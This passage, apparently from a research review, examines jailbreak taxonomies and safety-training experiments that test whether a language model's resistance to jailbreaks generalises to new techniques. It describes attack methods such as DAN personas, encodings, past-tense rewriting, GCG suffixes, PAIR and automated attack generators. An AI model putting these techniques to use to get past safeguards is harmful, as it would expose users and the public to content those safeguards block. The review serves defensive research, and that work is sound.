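The benchmark does not test whether new jailbreaks fit old categories. Its attacks all come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. In a summary of the taxonomy's release, MLCommons (2026) recommends choosing attacks by their documented mechanisms rather than from ad hoc collections. This is sensible if the aim is balanced coverage, but it would make it hard to include an attack that works for reasons nobody has documented.

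### How finely to divide techniques

Whether a new jailbreak reuses an old technique depends on how broadly techniques are defined. Nearly every new jailbreak does if the only category is "disguising a harmful request", while no newly worded jailbreak does if every template is its own category. Researchers have used many levels of detail between these extremes. Among the earlier schemes that Zhou and colleagues review, one has three strategies for 78 jailbreaks, and another has 29 techniques for more than 600,000 prompts.

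The AI Security Leaderboard is among the more fine-grained taxonomies, with 67 primitives: 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. Two attacks can be the same composite in different wording, so separating primitives, composites and variants lets a researcher state which level a new attack has changed.

Studies differ on where one attack technique ends and the next begins. Timm and colleagues list encodings separately, so Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, are different techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues put Base64 and other encodings in one category, together with emojis and languages that have little training data. If a model trained to resist ROT13 attacks also resists Base64 attacks, this counts as transfer to a new technique under the first scheme, but as transfer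 to another form of an old one under the second.

Researchers don't agree on how to classify even DAN, the most famous jailbreak. Giarrusso and colleagues describe it as fictional framing combined with conflicting goals, though it also seems an obvious case of role play. Under the MLCommons rules, it would probably belong with direct attempts to override the model's policies, a category that includes personas and templates with many rules. A researcher who filtered role play out of a training set using one scheme's labels could therefore leave hundreds of DAN prompts in it.

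A broad label can also cover an uneven mix of variants. Since 240 of the 331 role-play occurrences in the student attacks involved an imaginary AI, a model trained on them would learn about role play mostly from that variant. If it later failed against a prompt that asked it to play a chemist, it might not have learned to resist role play, or playing a chemist might be a different technique from role play involving an imaginary AI.

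A reasonable way to choose between divisions is to see which one predicts something. Timm and colleagues compared randomly assembled variants that contained a given primitive with variants that did not. Some of the primitives that their expert attacker tended to choose raised the success rate, while some that the expert avoided did nothing or lowered it. A few techniques helped across all the models and types of harm, and others helped only with some. If a technique has a similar effect in many combinations, it is a real unit of attack. Two techniques whose effects always match could share a category without much loss. This test only establishes units on the attacker's side, and a model might group the same attacks differently.

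### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Some of the categories are so broad that almost any attack seems to fit them. Zhou and colleagues assign "implicit pattern", the type based on learned human behaviour, to 34 of their 43 methods, and they give 31 of the methods more than one type. Giarrusso and colleagues have a category for rewriting a request while keeping its intent, which covers any paraphrase. We learn very little about a new jailbreak by finding that it belongs to a category like that.

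In both studies, the researchers who built the scheme also applied it, and knowing a scheme makes it easier to find its categories. Zhou and colleagues had three people label each method independently, which is better than having one. But all three shared the same definitions and assumptions, and the labels they agreed on after discussion don't show how often they agreed beforehand. Giarrusso and colleagues report no measure of agreement between annotators.

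The one test with an outside annotator used a language model, GPT-5. It was given 91 successful jailbreak conversations without the target model's last reply, and was asked which techniques were likely to make the target comply. With the scheme in its instructions, GPT-5 recovered on average 26% of the human labels at the family level, compared with 22% without it. At the next level down, it recovered 20%. GPT-5 may be bad at this task, and the question it was asked may not match what the human annotators labelled. Still, these figures are low enough to raise doubt that a person who had read only the definitions would reproduce the labels.

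Attackers and researchers also copy one another. Timm and colleagues took most of their primitives from papers, code repositories and online forums, and the MLCommons benchmark uses only existing attacks. Maple and colleagues point out that well-publicised styles such as role play dominate informal collections, while less visible methods are underrepresented. People may therefore reuse techniques more because they are well known than because few others exist. Developers benefit from the reuse either way while it lasts, but attackers who use role play out of habit will presumably stop once it no longer works. There would be better evidence that the set of techniques is small if people who had never seen a public jailbreak independently came up with the same ones.

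Machine-optimised attacks pose a different problem. An automated search can find a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. These suffixes contain no persona, excuse or other trick that a reader would recognise, and each of the four schemes handles optimised attacks differently.

| Scheme | Labels per attack | Treatment of optimised attacks |
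|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Often several | A separate class for attacks that rely mainly on optimised triggers |
| Maple and colleagues | One | Optimised rewording grouped with paraphrase and synonym swaps |
| Timm and colleagues | Several primitives | Left out if the attacker searches against a live model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Often several | Mostly learned human behaviour, often with dependence on how an answer begins |

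GCG, the best-known suffix attack, fits poorly in one of the types Zhou and colleagues assign it to. They define that type by patterns of human behaviour, yet they also class GCG's prompts as unnatural text. Their other label for GCG, dependence on how an answer begins, seems more accurate. Giarrusso and colleagues have two possible places for triggers like GCG's suffixes, since they also mention them under an ordinary category for short trigger phrases.

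The difficulty is mainly with meaningless strings, not with all automated attacks. Some search methods use a language model to rewrite readable prompts, and the results can contain role play or persuasion like any other jailbreak. But the strings are important even though they are few. The automated class made up only 51 of the 1,364 student conversations, but 12 of those succeeded, the highest rate of any class. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live model because of their cost, though they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Leaving these attacks out of a study will make reuse look more complete than it is.

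### A test that the claim could fail

Researchers could test whether new jailbreaks reuse old techniques by fixing the categories before collecting the attacks. The MLCommons taxonomy is a good candidate because it dates from February 2026 and its placement rules are public. Researchers would first have to add a rule for composite attacks, or many of the most interesting cases would be excluded. They could then apply the taxonomy, without further changes, to jailbreaks that appeared after it, with "none of these" as a possible answer.

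The annotators should not be the people who wrote the categories, and they should not know which prompts are jailbreaks. To hide this, the researchers would mix the jailbreaks with ordinary prompts of similar length and style. Some of the ordinary prompts would also need to include characters, translations and structured data, and some would need to ask about sensitive subjects, or the annotators could use these features to pick out the jailbreaks. Each annotator should work alone so that the researchers can measure agreement before any discussion.

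The ordinary prompts also provide a chance baseline. If annotators would find technique i in an unrelated prompt with probability q_i, independently of the others, the chance that they find at least one technique from the list is

b = 1 − Π (1 − q_i)

If every q_i is 5%, b is about 58% for a list of 17 techniques and 97% for a list of 67. So a long list of narrow techniques can fit nearly everything, just as a short list of broad ones can.

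Now let c be the share of new jailbreaks in which annotators find a known technique. If jailbreaks with no real reuse match the list as often as unrelated prompts do, the share that truly reuse a technique is

r = (c − b) / (1 − b)

If annotators found a known technique in 98% of new jailbreaks, r would be about 95% with the shorter list and about 38% with the longer one. Real annotators would not apply labels independently or at equal rates, so researchers should measure b directly. Role play may have a high baseline because people often ask chatbots to play characters for innocent reasons. The label would still be meaningful, but finding role play in a jailbreak would be unsurprising.

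The formula does not apply to a scheme that requires exactly one label per prompt, because annotators will then always find a match. The relevant measure for such a scheme is how much more often independent annotators choose the same label than they would by chance. High agreement would show that the rules are clear, but not that they divide attacks in a helpful way.

The old technique should also contribute to the new jailbreak's success. A jailbreak might contain a familiar persona but succeed for another reason. A researcher can test this by removing the persona, leaving the rest unchanged and seeing whether the success rate falls. Wei and colleagues ran a similar check when they replaced a required enthusiastic opening with "Hello!", and the attack mostly stopped working. Removing parts is harder when they depend on each other, but even a rough check would catch techniques that have no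 effect.

### What reuse implies for a trained model

Even if such a test found that nearly all new jailbreaks reuse old techniques, it would be a finding about attackers. Suppose that a share r of new attacks reuse techniques from a model's training set in new wording. If the model resists a share a of those attacks and a share u of the rest, its overall resistance is

R = r·a + (1 − r)·u

Studies of attacks can estimate r, the share of new jailbreaks that reuse old techniques, but not a, the share of those jailbreaks that a model resists. Suppose two models face the same attacks, with r = 90%, and each resists 10% of the jailbreaks that use new techniques (u = 10%). A model that has learned to resist techniques might have a = 80%, so it would resist 73% of new jailbreaks overall. A model that has memorised wordings might have a = 15%, so it would resist about 15% overall.

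If r were 10%, the model that had learned techniques would resist only 17% of new attacks. The primitives account is therefore not very useful unless reuse is high, although it could be true of a model even if attackers never reused a technique.

Reuse can also make a model that has only memorised templates look more robust than it is. People who copy a technique often copy some of its text, so a new jailbreak may contain whole sentences from an old one. A model that resists the new jailbreak might be responding to those sentences, and readers couldn't tell this from the label "role play". If models instead resist jailbreaks by recognising harm, it makes little difference whether the technique is old or new.

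The MLCommons results show that knowing how an attack works is not enough to explain why a model refuses it. Across all the models, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues knew the mechanism of every attack but could not tell why this happened. They suggest that the models may be truly robust, may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or may have refused because they recognised signs of a jailbreak. The judging or output settings may also have affected the scores.

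## Training experiments that vary the attacks

If a researcher trains two copies of a model on different attacks, any difference in what they then resist is evidence about what they learned from those attacks. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design. The results of two, which used the Egida and TRIDENT datasets, seem to conflict on whether training on a wider variety of attacks makes a model more robust.

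In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion asked whether refusal training generalises to the past tense. Their attack turns a request for instructions into a question about history, so someone who wants to launder money asks how a financier once did it. The rewritten request uses no persona or code and is still easy to understand. Such rewrites raised the attack success rate on six of the seven models that *TRIDENT* tested, for example from 1% to 8% on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 23% to 44% on Llama 3.2 3B. WildTeaming, also from 2024, created new prompts by combining the tactics that Jiang and colleagues had mined, and the resulting corpus became a standard comparison for later training sets.

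### More attack styles

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, by a team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, introduced the Egida dataset. The team collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and rewrote them in 20 attack styles, which made 61,830 prompts including the plain versions. They set aside nine styles and three topics for testing. The test styles were DAN, seven variants of the FuzzLLM attack, and one variant of ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task.

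The team trained four models: the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. They ran each model on the training prompts and kept only those that got an unsafe answer. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a safe answer to its own unsafe one. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 training pairs, depending on how often it had answered unsafely.

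Two other models wrote the safe answers in response to the plain requests. The team reused the same safe answer for every jailbroken version of a request, so the training rewarded each model for replying as if the wrapper weren't there. According to the harm-recognition account, a robust model does something close to this, and training for it may have helped resistance spread beyond the training styles.

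Training on the full set lowered the attack success rate on unseen styles and topics by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples, except in Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3, agreed with human annotators 77.7% of the time after the team excluded answers that annotators marked as uncertain. The annotators agreed with each other about as often.

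This is evidence against the memorisation account, since the test templates were not in the training set. However, the split is by named style, and two styles can use the same technique. The training set contained two ReNeLLM variants, one using LaTeX and one using Python, and the third was in the test set. The training set also contained an "evil" instruction style, which may have something in common with DAN. For those attacks, the test may show only that resistance carries over to a new version of a familiar technique.

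The team trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles and, separately, on 1, 2, 4 or 6 topics. (The paper lists 11 jailbreak styles for training, so the twelfth is presumably the plain request.) More variety helped in some cases but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. The team concluded that variety is useful but "not fundamental".

The experiment doesn't fully separate variety from volume, though. The 2,153 to 6,410 pairs were spread over 12 styles, an average of only about 180 to 530 per style. Unless a few styles produced most of the failures, a model trained on one style must have had a small training set, and any set of 2,000 examples must have mixed several styles. The finding that volume matters more therefore rests partly on sets that were already varied.

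A second complication is that Meta and Alibaba had already given these models safety training, including DPO. If a model has some dormant resistance to many attacks, a few hundred examples of any one style might strengthen it about equally well. The differences between model families fit this idea. After only 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, a model nine times its size. The Egida team found nothing in the published training descriptions to explain the gap.

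A model might also resist unfamiliar attacks because it has become more likely to refuse any prompt. The team tested for this with OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Three of the four models refused about as often as before. Llama 3.1 70B, which became the safest, refused more than 20% of these prompts after nearly 4,000 training examples. When the team expanded the training data to 50,000 examples, refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose to as much as 35% on the main set and 70% on a harder subset. Over-refusal therefore probably explains part of the result for Llama 3.1 70B, but not the gains in the other three models at the original data size.

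OR-Bench prompts are not in jailbreak templates, so these results provide little evidence about whether the models react to the template itself. Every request inside a template in the training data was harmful, so training did not require the models to distinguish harmful requests in templates from harmless ones. The team tried mixing in general preference data, found that every mixture made the models less safe, and advised against it. Mixing in harmless requests inside attack templates might have had a different effect.

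### The same requests in different techniques

*TRIDENT* starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training. Earlier exposure to attacks is therefore less of a problem than with Egida, although the model's pretraining data may include some jailbreaks from the web. The team fine-tuned the model on harmful prompts paired with safe answers from GPT-4o mini. These answers identify the harm and suggest a better alternative.

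TRIDENT-Edge, one of the TRIDENT corpora, uses six attack methods: ciphers, code injection, translation into less common languages, past-tense rewriting, persona modulation (rewriting a request to suit a particular persona) and ReNeLLM. The team rewrote each request with all six, picked one version at random, and replaced the original with it only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B.

For the experiment on techniques, the team made three training sets from the same requests and trained a model on each. The first set contained the requests rewritten in the past tense, the second contained the requests after they were run through ReNeLLM, and the third contained the matching examples from the TRIDENT-Edge mixture. GPT-4o mini then rated the models' answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5, the worst rating, counted as a successful attack. This standard is stricter than that of most studies. In the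 results below, an attack success rate of 0.09 means that 9% of answers were rated 5.

| Training set | XSTest, past tense | AdvBench, persona modulation | DAN | JailbreakV | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Past tense only | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ReNeLLM only | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
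| Mixture | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The results seem at first to strongly support the primitives account. Training on the past tense cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 0.41 to 0.12 but did not reduce that of persona attacks, which rose slightly from 0.44 to 0.49. Training on the mixture, which included persona modulation, lowered the persona rate to 0.09.

The sizes of the gaps support the same conclusion. The mixture's lead over past-tense training was 40 points on persona attacks, a technique that only the mixture had covered, and between 6 and 15 points on everything else. Its lead over ReNeLLM training was 27 points on persona attacks, 17 on past-tense attacks, and at most 9 on the other five tests. This resembles the CE comparison in the six-primitive example, where one model has an advantage mainly on techniques that the other never saw.

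Some resistance also carried over to attacks that were in neither single-technique training set. DAN's success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.30 after past-tense training, to 0.26 after ReNeLLM training and to 0.20 after training on the mixture. The mixture result is not a clean test of transfer to a new technique, because the mixture includes persona modulation, which, like DAN, gives the model a character to play. The past-tense result is more striking, because past-tense questions and DAN have little in common beyond the harmful request.

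But the mixture also had stronger attacks, because it included only rewrites that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. TRIDENT describes no such filter for the single-technique sets. In a separate test on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, past-tense rewrites worked 8% of the time and ReNeLLM rewrites 9%, while prompts from TRIDENT-Edge worked 31% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 42%, 34% and 81%. TRIDENT attributes the high rates to the combination of tactics, but each prompt had gone through only one of the six methods. Much of the increase could come from selecting prompts that had already worked on a closely related model.

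The past-tense column suggests that this filter, or variety in general, made a difference. Training on the mixture brought past-tense attacks down to 0.03, compared with 0.12 for training on past-tense attacks alone. Both sets covered the technique, so coverage can't explain the mixture's advantage. The mixture also probably had far fewer past-tense examples, since they would have made up only about a sixth of it before filtering if the team chose methods at random.

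Another problem is that the same method produced the persona prompts for training and testing, so their wording may have been similar even though the harmful requests differed. A model that had learned the style of one prompt generator would do well on this test without having learned anything general about role play. The results show that training on the attack used in the test helps, which both the memorisation and primitives accounts predict.

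### What the other corpora add

TRIDENT also trained the same base model on seven corpora, with 3,000 examples from each. The results make the persona figures harder to interpret. The middle column below gives the share of each corpus's prompts that an automatic classifier labelled as role play, and the last two columns give attack success rates.

| Training corpus | Labelled role play | XSTest, past tense | AdvBench, persona modulation |
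|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| AART | 6% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AttaQ | 4% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| HH-RLHF | 2% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Safe-RLHF | 1% | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| WildBreak | 23% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| WildChat | 17% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 11% | 0.03 | 0.09 |

AART combines elements within categories of risk, and AttaQ draws partly on Wikipedia descriptions of crimes. Neither was meant as a collection of jailbreaks, and both contain little role play. Training on them still reduced persona attacks to 0.15 and 0.19, much lower than the 0.49 that remained after past-tense training, so a lack of persona examples can't fully explain the 0.49. Perhaps training only on questions about the past is a poor substitute for training on direct requests, although the past-tense model did well on the direct requests in HarmBench.

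The success of AART and AttaQ fits the harm-recognition account, as do AttentionSwitch's results with plain harmful requests. It could also fit the diversity account, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the primitives account, in which a model resists only the techniques it was trained on.

The amount of role play in a corpus poorly predicted its effect. WildChat had about four times as much as AttaQ, but the model trained on WildChat resisted persona attacks less well. The choice of base model mattered too. Training Gemma 7B on WildBreak, the corpus from WildTeaming, lowered the success rate of persona attacks only from 0.75 to 0.71. TRIDENT-Edge, with about half as much role play, lowered it to 0.31. "Role play" may be too broad a label to predict transfer, or the answers in the corpora may have mattered as much as the prompts.

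There is some evidence that the answers affected the results. HH-RLHF, the worst corpus in the table, kept its original answers, as did Safe-RLHF. TRIDENT generated answers for AART, AttaQ, WildBreak and WildChat, which had none. HH-RLHF might have done better with generated answers too, so its result is not a fair test of its prompts.

WildBreak provides the best evidence here against the memorisation account. On a test set drawn from TRIDENT-Edge, the untrained Llama model had an attack success rate of 0.85. Training on TRIDENT-Edge reduced this to 0.18, and training on WildBreak, whose prompts came from a different pipeline, reduced it to 0.21. Training on AART and AttaQ reduced it to 0.34 and 0.29 respectively. Most of the resistance to TRIDENT-Edge attacks therefore didn't require training on TRIDENT-Edge prompts. WildBreak contains a wide range of tactics, so this result could support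 either the primitives or the diversity account.

TRIDENT does not state the size of the training sets in its experiment on techniques. They probably had 3,000 examples each, because the mixture's scores in that experiment match those of the 3,000-example TRIDENT-Edge model on every benchmark that can be compared. But if the team reused that model's results, the mixture may not have contained exactly the same requests as the two single-technique sets.

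### Changing only the vocabulary

The clearest support for the diversity account comes from an experiment that used no attack techniques. TRIDENT made two less varied versions of TRIDENT-Core, its corpus of plain harmful requests. For one, a language model rewrote the requests in simpler words while keeping their intent. For the other, TRIDENT selected requests that shared a lot of wording. It trained the base model on 3,000 examples from each version and 3,000 from the original.

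| Training set | HarmBench | XSTest | AdvBench | BaseBench | CoreBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Similar requests | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Simplified requests | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Original | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

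BaseBench comes from four of the older corpora, and CoreBench comes from TRIDENT-Core. TRIDENT-Core did best on all seven tests, and on average it lowered the attack success rate about twice as much as BaseBench and CoreBench. Variety made a clear difference with the number of examples fixed and no jailbreak methods involved.

The simplified set is the better comparison, since selecting requests with similar wording probably also narrows their subjects. That would matter because, in another TRIDENT experiment, a model trained on only two of the 14 categories of harm did somewhat better in those two and worse in the others. Even simplifying a request can make it vaguer or milder. Still, two quite different ways of reducing variety had almost the same average effect, which is encouraging.

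Memorisation can also explain this result, because a training set with a larger vocabulary will contain close matches for more of the test prompts. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare results on test prompts whose wording is equally far from both training sets. The experiment also concerns the phrasing of harmful requests, so it does not show that varying the attack wrappers would have a similar benefit.

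### Why Egida and TRIDENT disagree

Training on twelve attack styles instead of one made little difference in Egida, while training on six methods instead of one made a large difference in TRIDENT. Egida tested on styles that were at least nominally missing from every training set, whereas TRIDENT's largest gains came on attacks that were in the mixture but not in the single-technique sets. Both results fit the idea that training mainly helps against techniques in the training set. If so, adding unrelated styles should do little, as in Egida, and adding the tested technique should do a lot, as in TRIDENT.

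That explanation doesn't cover the mixture's smaller advantages of 5 to 10 points on DAN, JailbreakV and HarmBench. The filter probably contributes to those. Every Egida training set, however many styles it had, contained only prompts that had succeeded against the model to be trained, while in TRIDENT only the mixture had a comparable filter. The difficulty of the prompts may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of variety.

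The models also started from very different points. The Egida models had already learned to refuse, and the team reports that even the most successful attack style worked only around 5% of the time after training, so more variety could help only a little. The TRIDENT model had not yet learned to refuse, and a narrow training set left it with many weaknesses that a broader one could fix.

Finally, the training methods differed. Egida trained models to prefer a safe answer to their own unsafe one, whereas TRIDENT trained them only to imitate safe answers. This difference alone could explain some of the disagreement, since Han and colleagues got very different amounts of transfer from the same prompts by changing the training procedure.

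Coverage and the filter seem the most likely explanations, and researchers could test the first using Egida's public data. They could add the LaTeX and Python versions of ReNeLLM to a small training set. If coverage matters, the success rate of the unseen ReNeLLM variant should fall more than DAN's. If both rates fall equally whichever styles the researchers add, the models are probably learning something more general.

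### Attacks from different generators

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) mainly tried to build a better attack generator, but they also trained models on the prompts the generators produced. Their generator is a small language model that writes prompts for a target model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. The generator receives a reward R(y) for each prompt y, based on a classifier's toxicity scores for the target's answers.

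Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this reward, and the generator tends to end up repeating a few prompts that work. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead aims to produce each prompt with probability

π(y) = R(y) / Z

where Z is the total reward over all possible prompts. In principle, the generator should then find many kinds of successful attack. In practice nobody can calculate Z, and the usual version has to learn an estimate of it, which makes training unstable. Kwon and colleagues compare prompts in pairs and minimise

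[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

so that Z cancels out. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, which may differ only by noise, and give no credit for gibberish.

Stable-GFlowNet produced far more varied prompts than the usual GFlowNet, with almost the same success rate. Out of 1,024 prompts, 93.75% succeeded for the usual GFlowNet and 92.55% for Stable-GFlowNet. Grouping the successful prompts by meaning gave about 18 clusters for the usual GFlowNet and 134 for Stable-GFlowNet. The usual GFlowNet used a vocabulary of 78 words, compared with 1,521 for Stable-GFlowNet.

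Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the target on attacks from four generators, using about 900 attacks from each. The other two generators were Jailbreak-R1, a larger model trained against several targets, and Rainbow Teaming, which searches a fixed grid of topics and styles. All the copies learned to refuse, and they also trained on the same two public sets of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

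| Attack | No extra training | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 64.13 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 4.82 | 0.55 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |

A model trained on GFlowNet's repetitive attacks failed against 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, while a model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed against only 0.03% of GFlowNet's. The two sets were about the same size and had similar success rates against the original target, so the comparison is a fairly good test of variety. The result favours the view that training on more varied attacks gives broader resistance.

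By several measures, Jailbreak-R1's prompts were even more varied than Stable-GFlowNet's, with a vocabulary of about 2,400 words and less repetition. But after training on them, 56.25% of Stable-GFlowNet attacks still succeeded against the model, more than twice as many as after training on the repetitive GFlowNet prompts. This may be partly because Jailbreak-R1 rarely succeeded against this target. Kwon and colleagues copied prompts to reach 900 training examples, so the set may have been about 75 successful attacks repeated a dozen times each.

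Another likely reason is that the generators are similar. The two GFlowNets learned from the same target and reward, so they may well write similar prompts. If so, the GFlowNet defence worked relatively well because the new attacks were close to the old ones, as the memorisation account would predict.

The table's row and column for Rainbow Teaming may be unreliable. The table lists a success rate of 66.11% for the attack against the original model, but elsewhere Kwon and colleagues count only 38 successful prompts out of 1,024 (3.7%). If the lower figure is right, the Rainbow Teaming defence was also trained on a few dozen attacks copied many times, and we can infer little from its weakness about attacks based on a grid of styles.

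This experiment can't separate the effect of varied techniques from the effect of varied topics, because each generator writes the entire prompt. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered seven categories of harm and GFlowNet's covered four, so the broader defence may have come from seeing more kinds of harmful request. Kwon and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and scores barely moved from 60.4%, but a model can do equally well on MMLU and still refuse anything that looks like an attack.

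### Varying the harmful answers

Training a model to avoid more varied answers may help even if the prompts stay the same. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) collected harmful answers by sampling a model repeatedly on fixed prompts. They compared independent sampling, diverse beam search, and their own method, PDPS. PDPS starts 1,024 short answers, repeatedly discards those that are unlikely or too similar to the others, and finishes only the remaining 64.

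They then trained the model by reinforcement learning to avoid the harmful answers and give its usual refusals. To test it, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The success rate fell from 0.75 before this training to 0.41 when the training used answers from diverse beam search, 0.36 with independent samples and 0.24 with PDPS.

These rates look high because the test gives the model 64 chances to fail, so they are not comparable with those from Egida or TRIDENT. If every prompt were equally risky, a rate of 0.75 would mean that about 2.1% of individual answers were harmful, and 0.24 would mean about 0.4%.

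Hajra and colleagues attribute the result to the wider range of failures that PDPS finds. But PDPS also succeeds on more prompts, so it may have supplied more training examples or covered more of the harmful requests. They did not report how many examples each method supplied, or which model and test set they used.

The starting rate of 0.75 matches their earlier results for Qwen 2.5 7B on AdvBench and for Llama 2 13B on another benchmark, so they probably trained one of these two models. For Qwen, diverse beam search had found harmful answers to 88% of prompts and independent sampling to 75%, but the answers from independent sampling were more varied. If they trained Qwen, the more varied set produced the safer model despite covering fewer prompts, which would be decent evidence that variety itself helped. If they trained Llama, coverage of prompts could explain the ranking just as well,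 because diverse beam search had found far fewer failures than independent sampling.

Whichever model it was, the study does not test transfer to a new attack, because it never varied the attack prompts or held out a family of jailbreaks. It supports a broad version of the diversity account, as does Chen and colleagues' work on varied internal failures.

### How well the comparisons isolate the attacks

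The table below scores the main comparisons on the factors that a fair test should hold constant.

| Comparison | Corpus size | Harmful topics | Attack strength | Safe answers | Refusal of harmless requests | Earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, number of styles | Partly matched | Unclear | Same filter for all | Same source | Checked by corpus size only | Not controlled |
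| *TRIDENT*, techniques | Probably matched | Matched by design | Not matched | Same source | Not checked | Mostly controlled |
| *TRIDENT*, vocabulary | Matched | Matched only in the simplified set | Unclear | Same source | Not checked | Mostly controlled |
| Kwon and colleagues, generators | Matched by copying | Not matched | Similar for the two GFlowNets only | Refusals throughout | Not checked | Not controlled |
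| Hajra and colleagues, harmful answers | Unclear | Unclear | Same sampled prompts, different failures | Model's own refusals | Not checked | Not controlled |

TRIDENT's experiment on techniques comes closest to testing the primitives account, because it keeps the requests the same and starts from a base model. Its main weakness is that the attacks differ in strength. The Egida experiment handles attack strength better, but its models had already been through safety training, so it is hard to know what they learned from the new examples.

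The evidence is weakest for harmless requests. TRIDENT found that training made answers to ordinary instructions more helpful, but the comparison was with a base model that often repeated the question or wandered off the subject. None of these comparisons tested harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, so a model that refused anything involving a persona would have looked like a success.

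None of these studies isolated new combinations of familiar techniques either, as the BC test does in the six-primitive example. WildBreak combines tactics in its training prompts, but TRIDENT did not check whether every part of a test attack had appeared separately in training. The main prediction that separates the primitives account from memorisation is therefore still largely untested in these studies.

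A modest extension of TRIDENT would fill much of this gap. It would apply the same filter to every training set, add a set that uses only personas, and generate the persona prompts for the test with a different method from the one used for training. The primitives account predicts that persona training would work better against the new personas, and that past-tense training would work better against newly worded questions about the past. Adding attacks that combine the two techniques would test whether a model trained on each separately can resist them together. Harmless requests in the same wrappers would show whether the model had only learned to refuse the wrappers.

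## Robustness gained without training on jailbreak text

The experiments described so far varied the attacks in the training set. Other researchers have trained models on plainly worded harmful requests, with no attacks included, and then tried to jailbreak the models. If such a model resists, neither memorised templates nor techniques learned from that training set can fully explain why. But most of these models had already learned to refuse during their developers' safety training, which may have included jailbreaks.

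### Plain requests instead of jailbreaks

*AttentionSwitch* comes closest to a controlled version of this experiment. The defence leaves a chat model's weights unchanged and acts on its attention heads, the units that let the model use earlier words as it processes the current one. It multiplies the output of a fifth of the heads, each by a number between 1/5 and 5 that depends on what that head is processing. It can therefore strengthen or weaken a head's contribution but can't add anything new to it.

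The team trained the defence on five chat models, using 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with ordinary answers. Three runs differed only in their harmful prompts. One used plain requests, another used jailbreaks written by people, and the third used requests with suffixes from GCG, the attack that searches for meaningless strings. A fourth run used five of each. The team then tested every model on nine kinds of new prompts, with 235 of each kind. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

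| Harmful training prompts | Rejected, all nine kinds | Rejected, human-written | Rejected, PAIR | Over-refusal | Ordinary requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.21 | 57.19 | 48.93 | 8.64 | 99.08 |
| Plain requests | 96.44 | 94.38 | 93.79 | 10.32 | 98.52 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32 | 98.89 | 98.47 | 11.12 | 97.00 |
| GCG suffixes | 97.18 | 93.70 | 92.25 | 11.44 | 97.96 |
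| Five of each | 96.58 | 88.68 | 92.26 | 10.08 | 97.68 |

Training on plain requests alone produced most of the improvement, with only a small rise in over-refusal. The team measured over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football. They did not test harmless requests inside jailbreak templates.

Training on human-written jailbreaks made the models more resistant to PAIR, an attack none of them had trained on, than training on plain requests did. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a readable prompt until the target complies. It succeeded 6.2% of the time against models trained on plain requests and 1.5% of the time against models trained on human-written jailbreaks. However, the models trained on jailbreaks also failed to help with 3.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 1.5% for the models trained on plain requests, so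 part of the gain may be a greater readiness to refuse.

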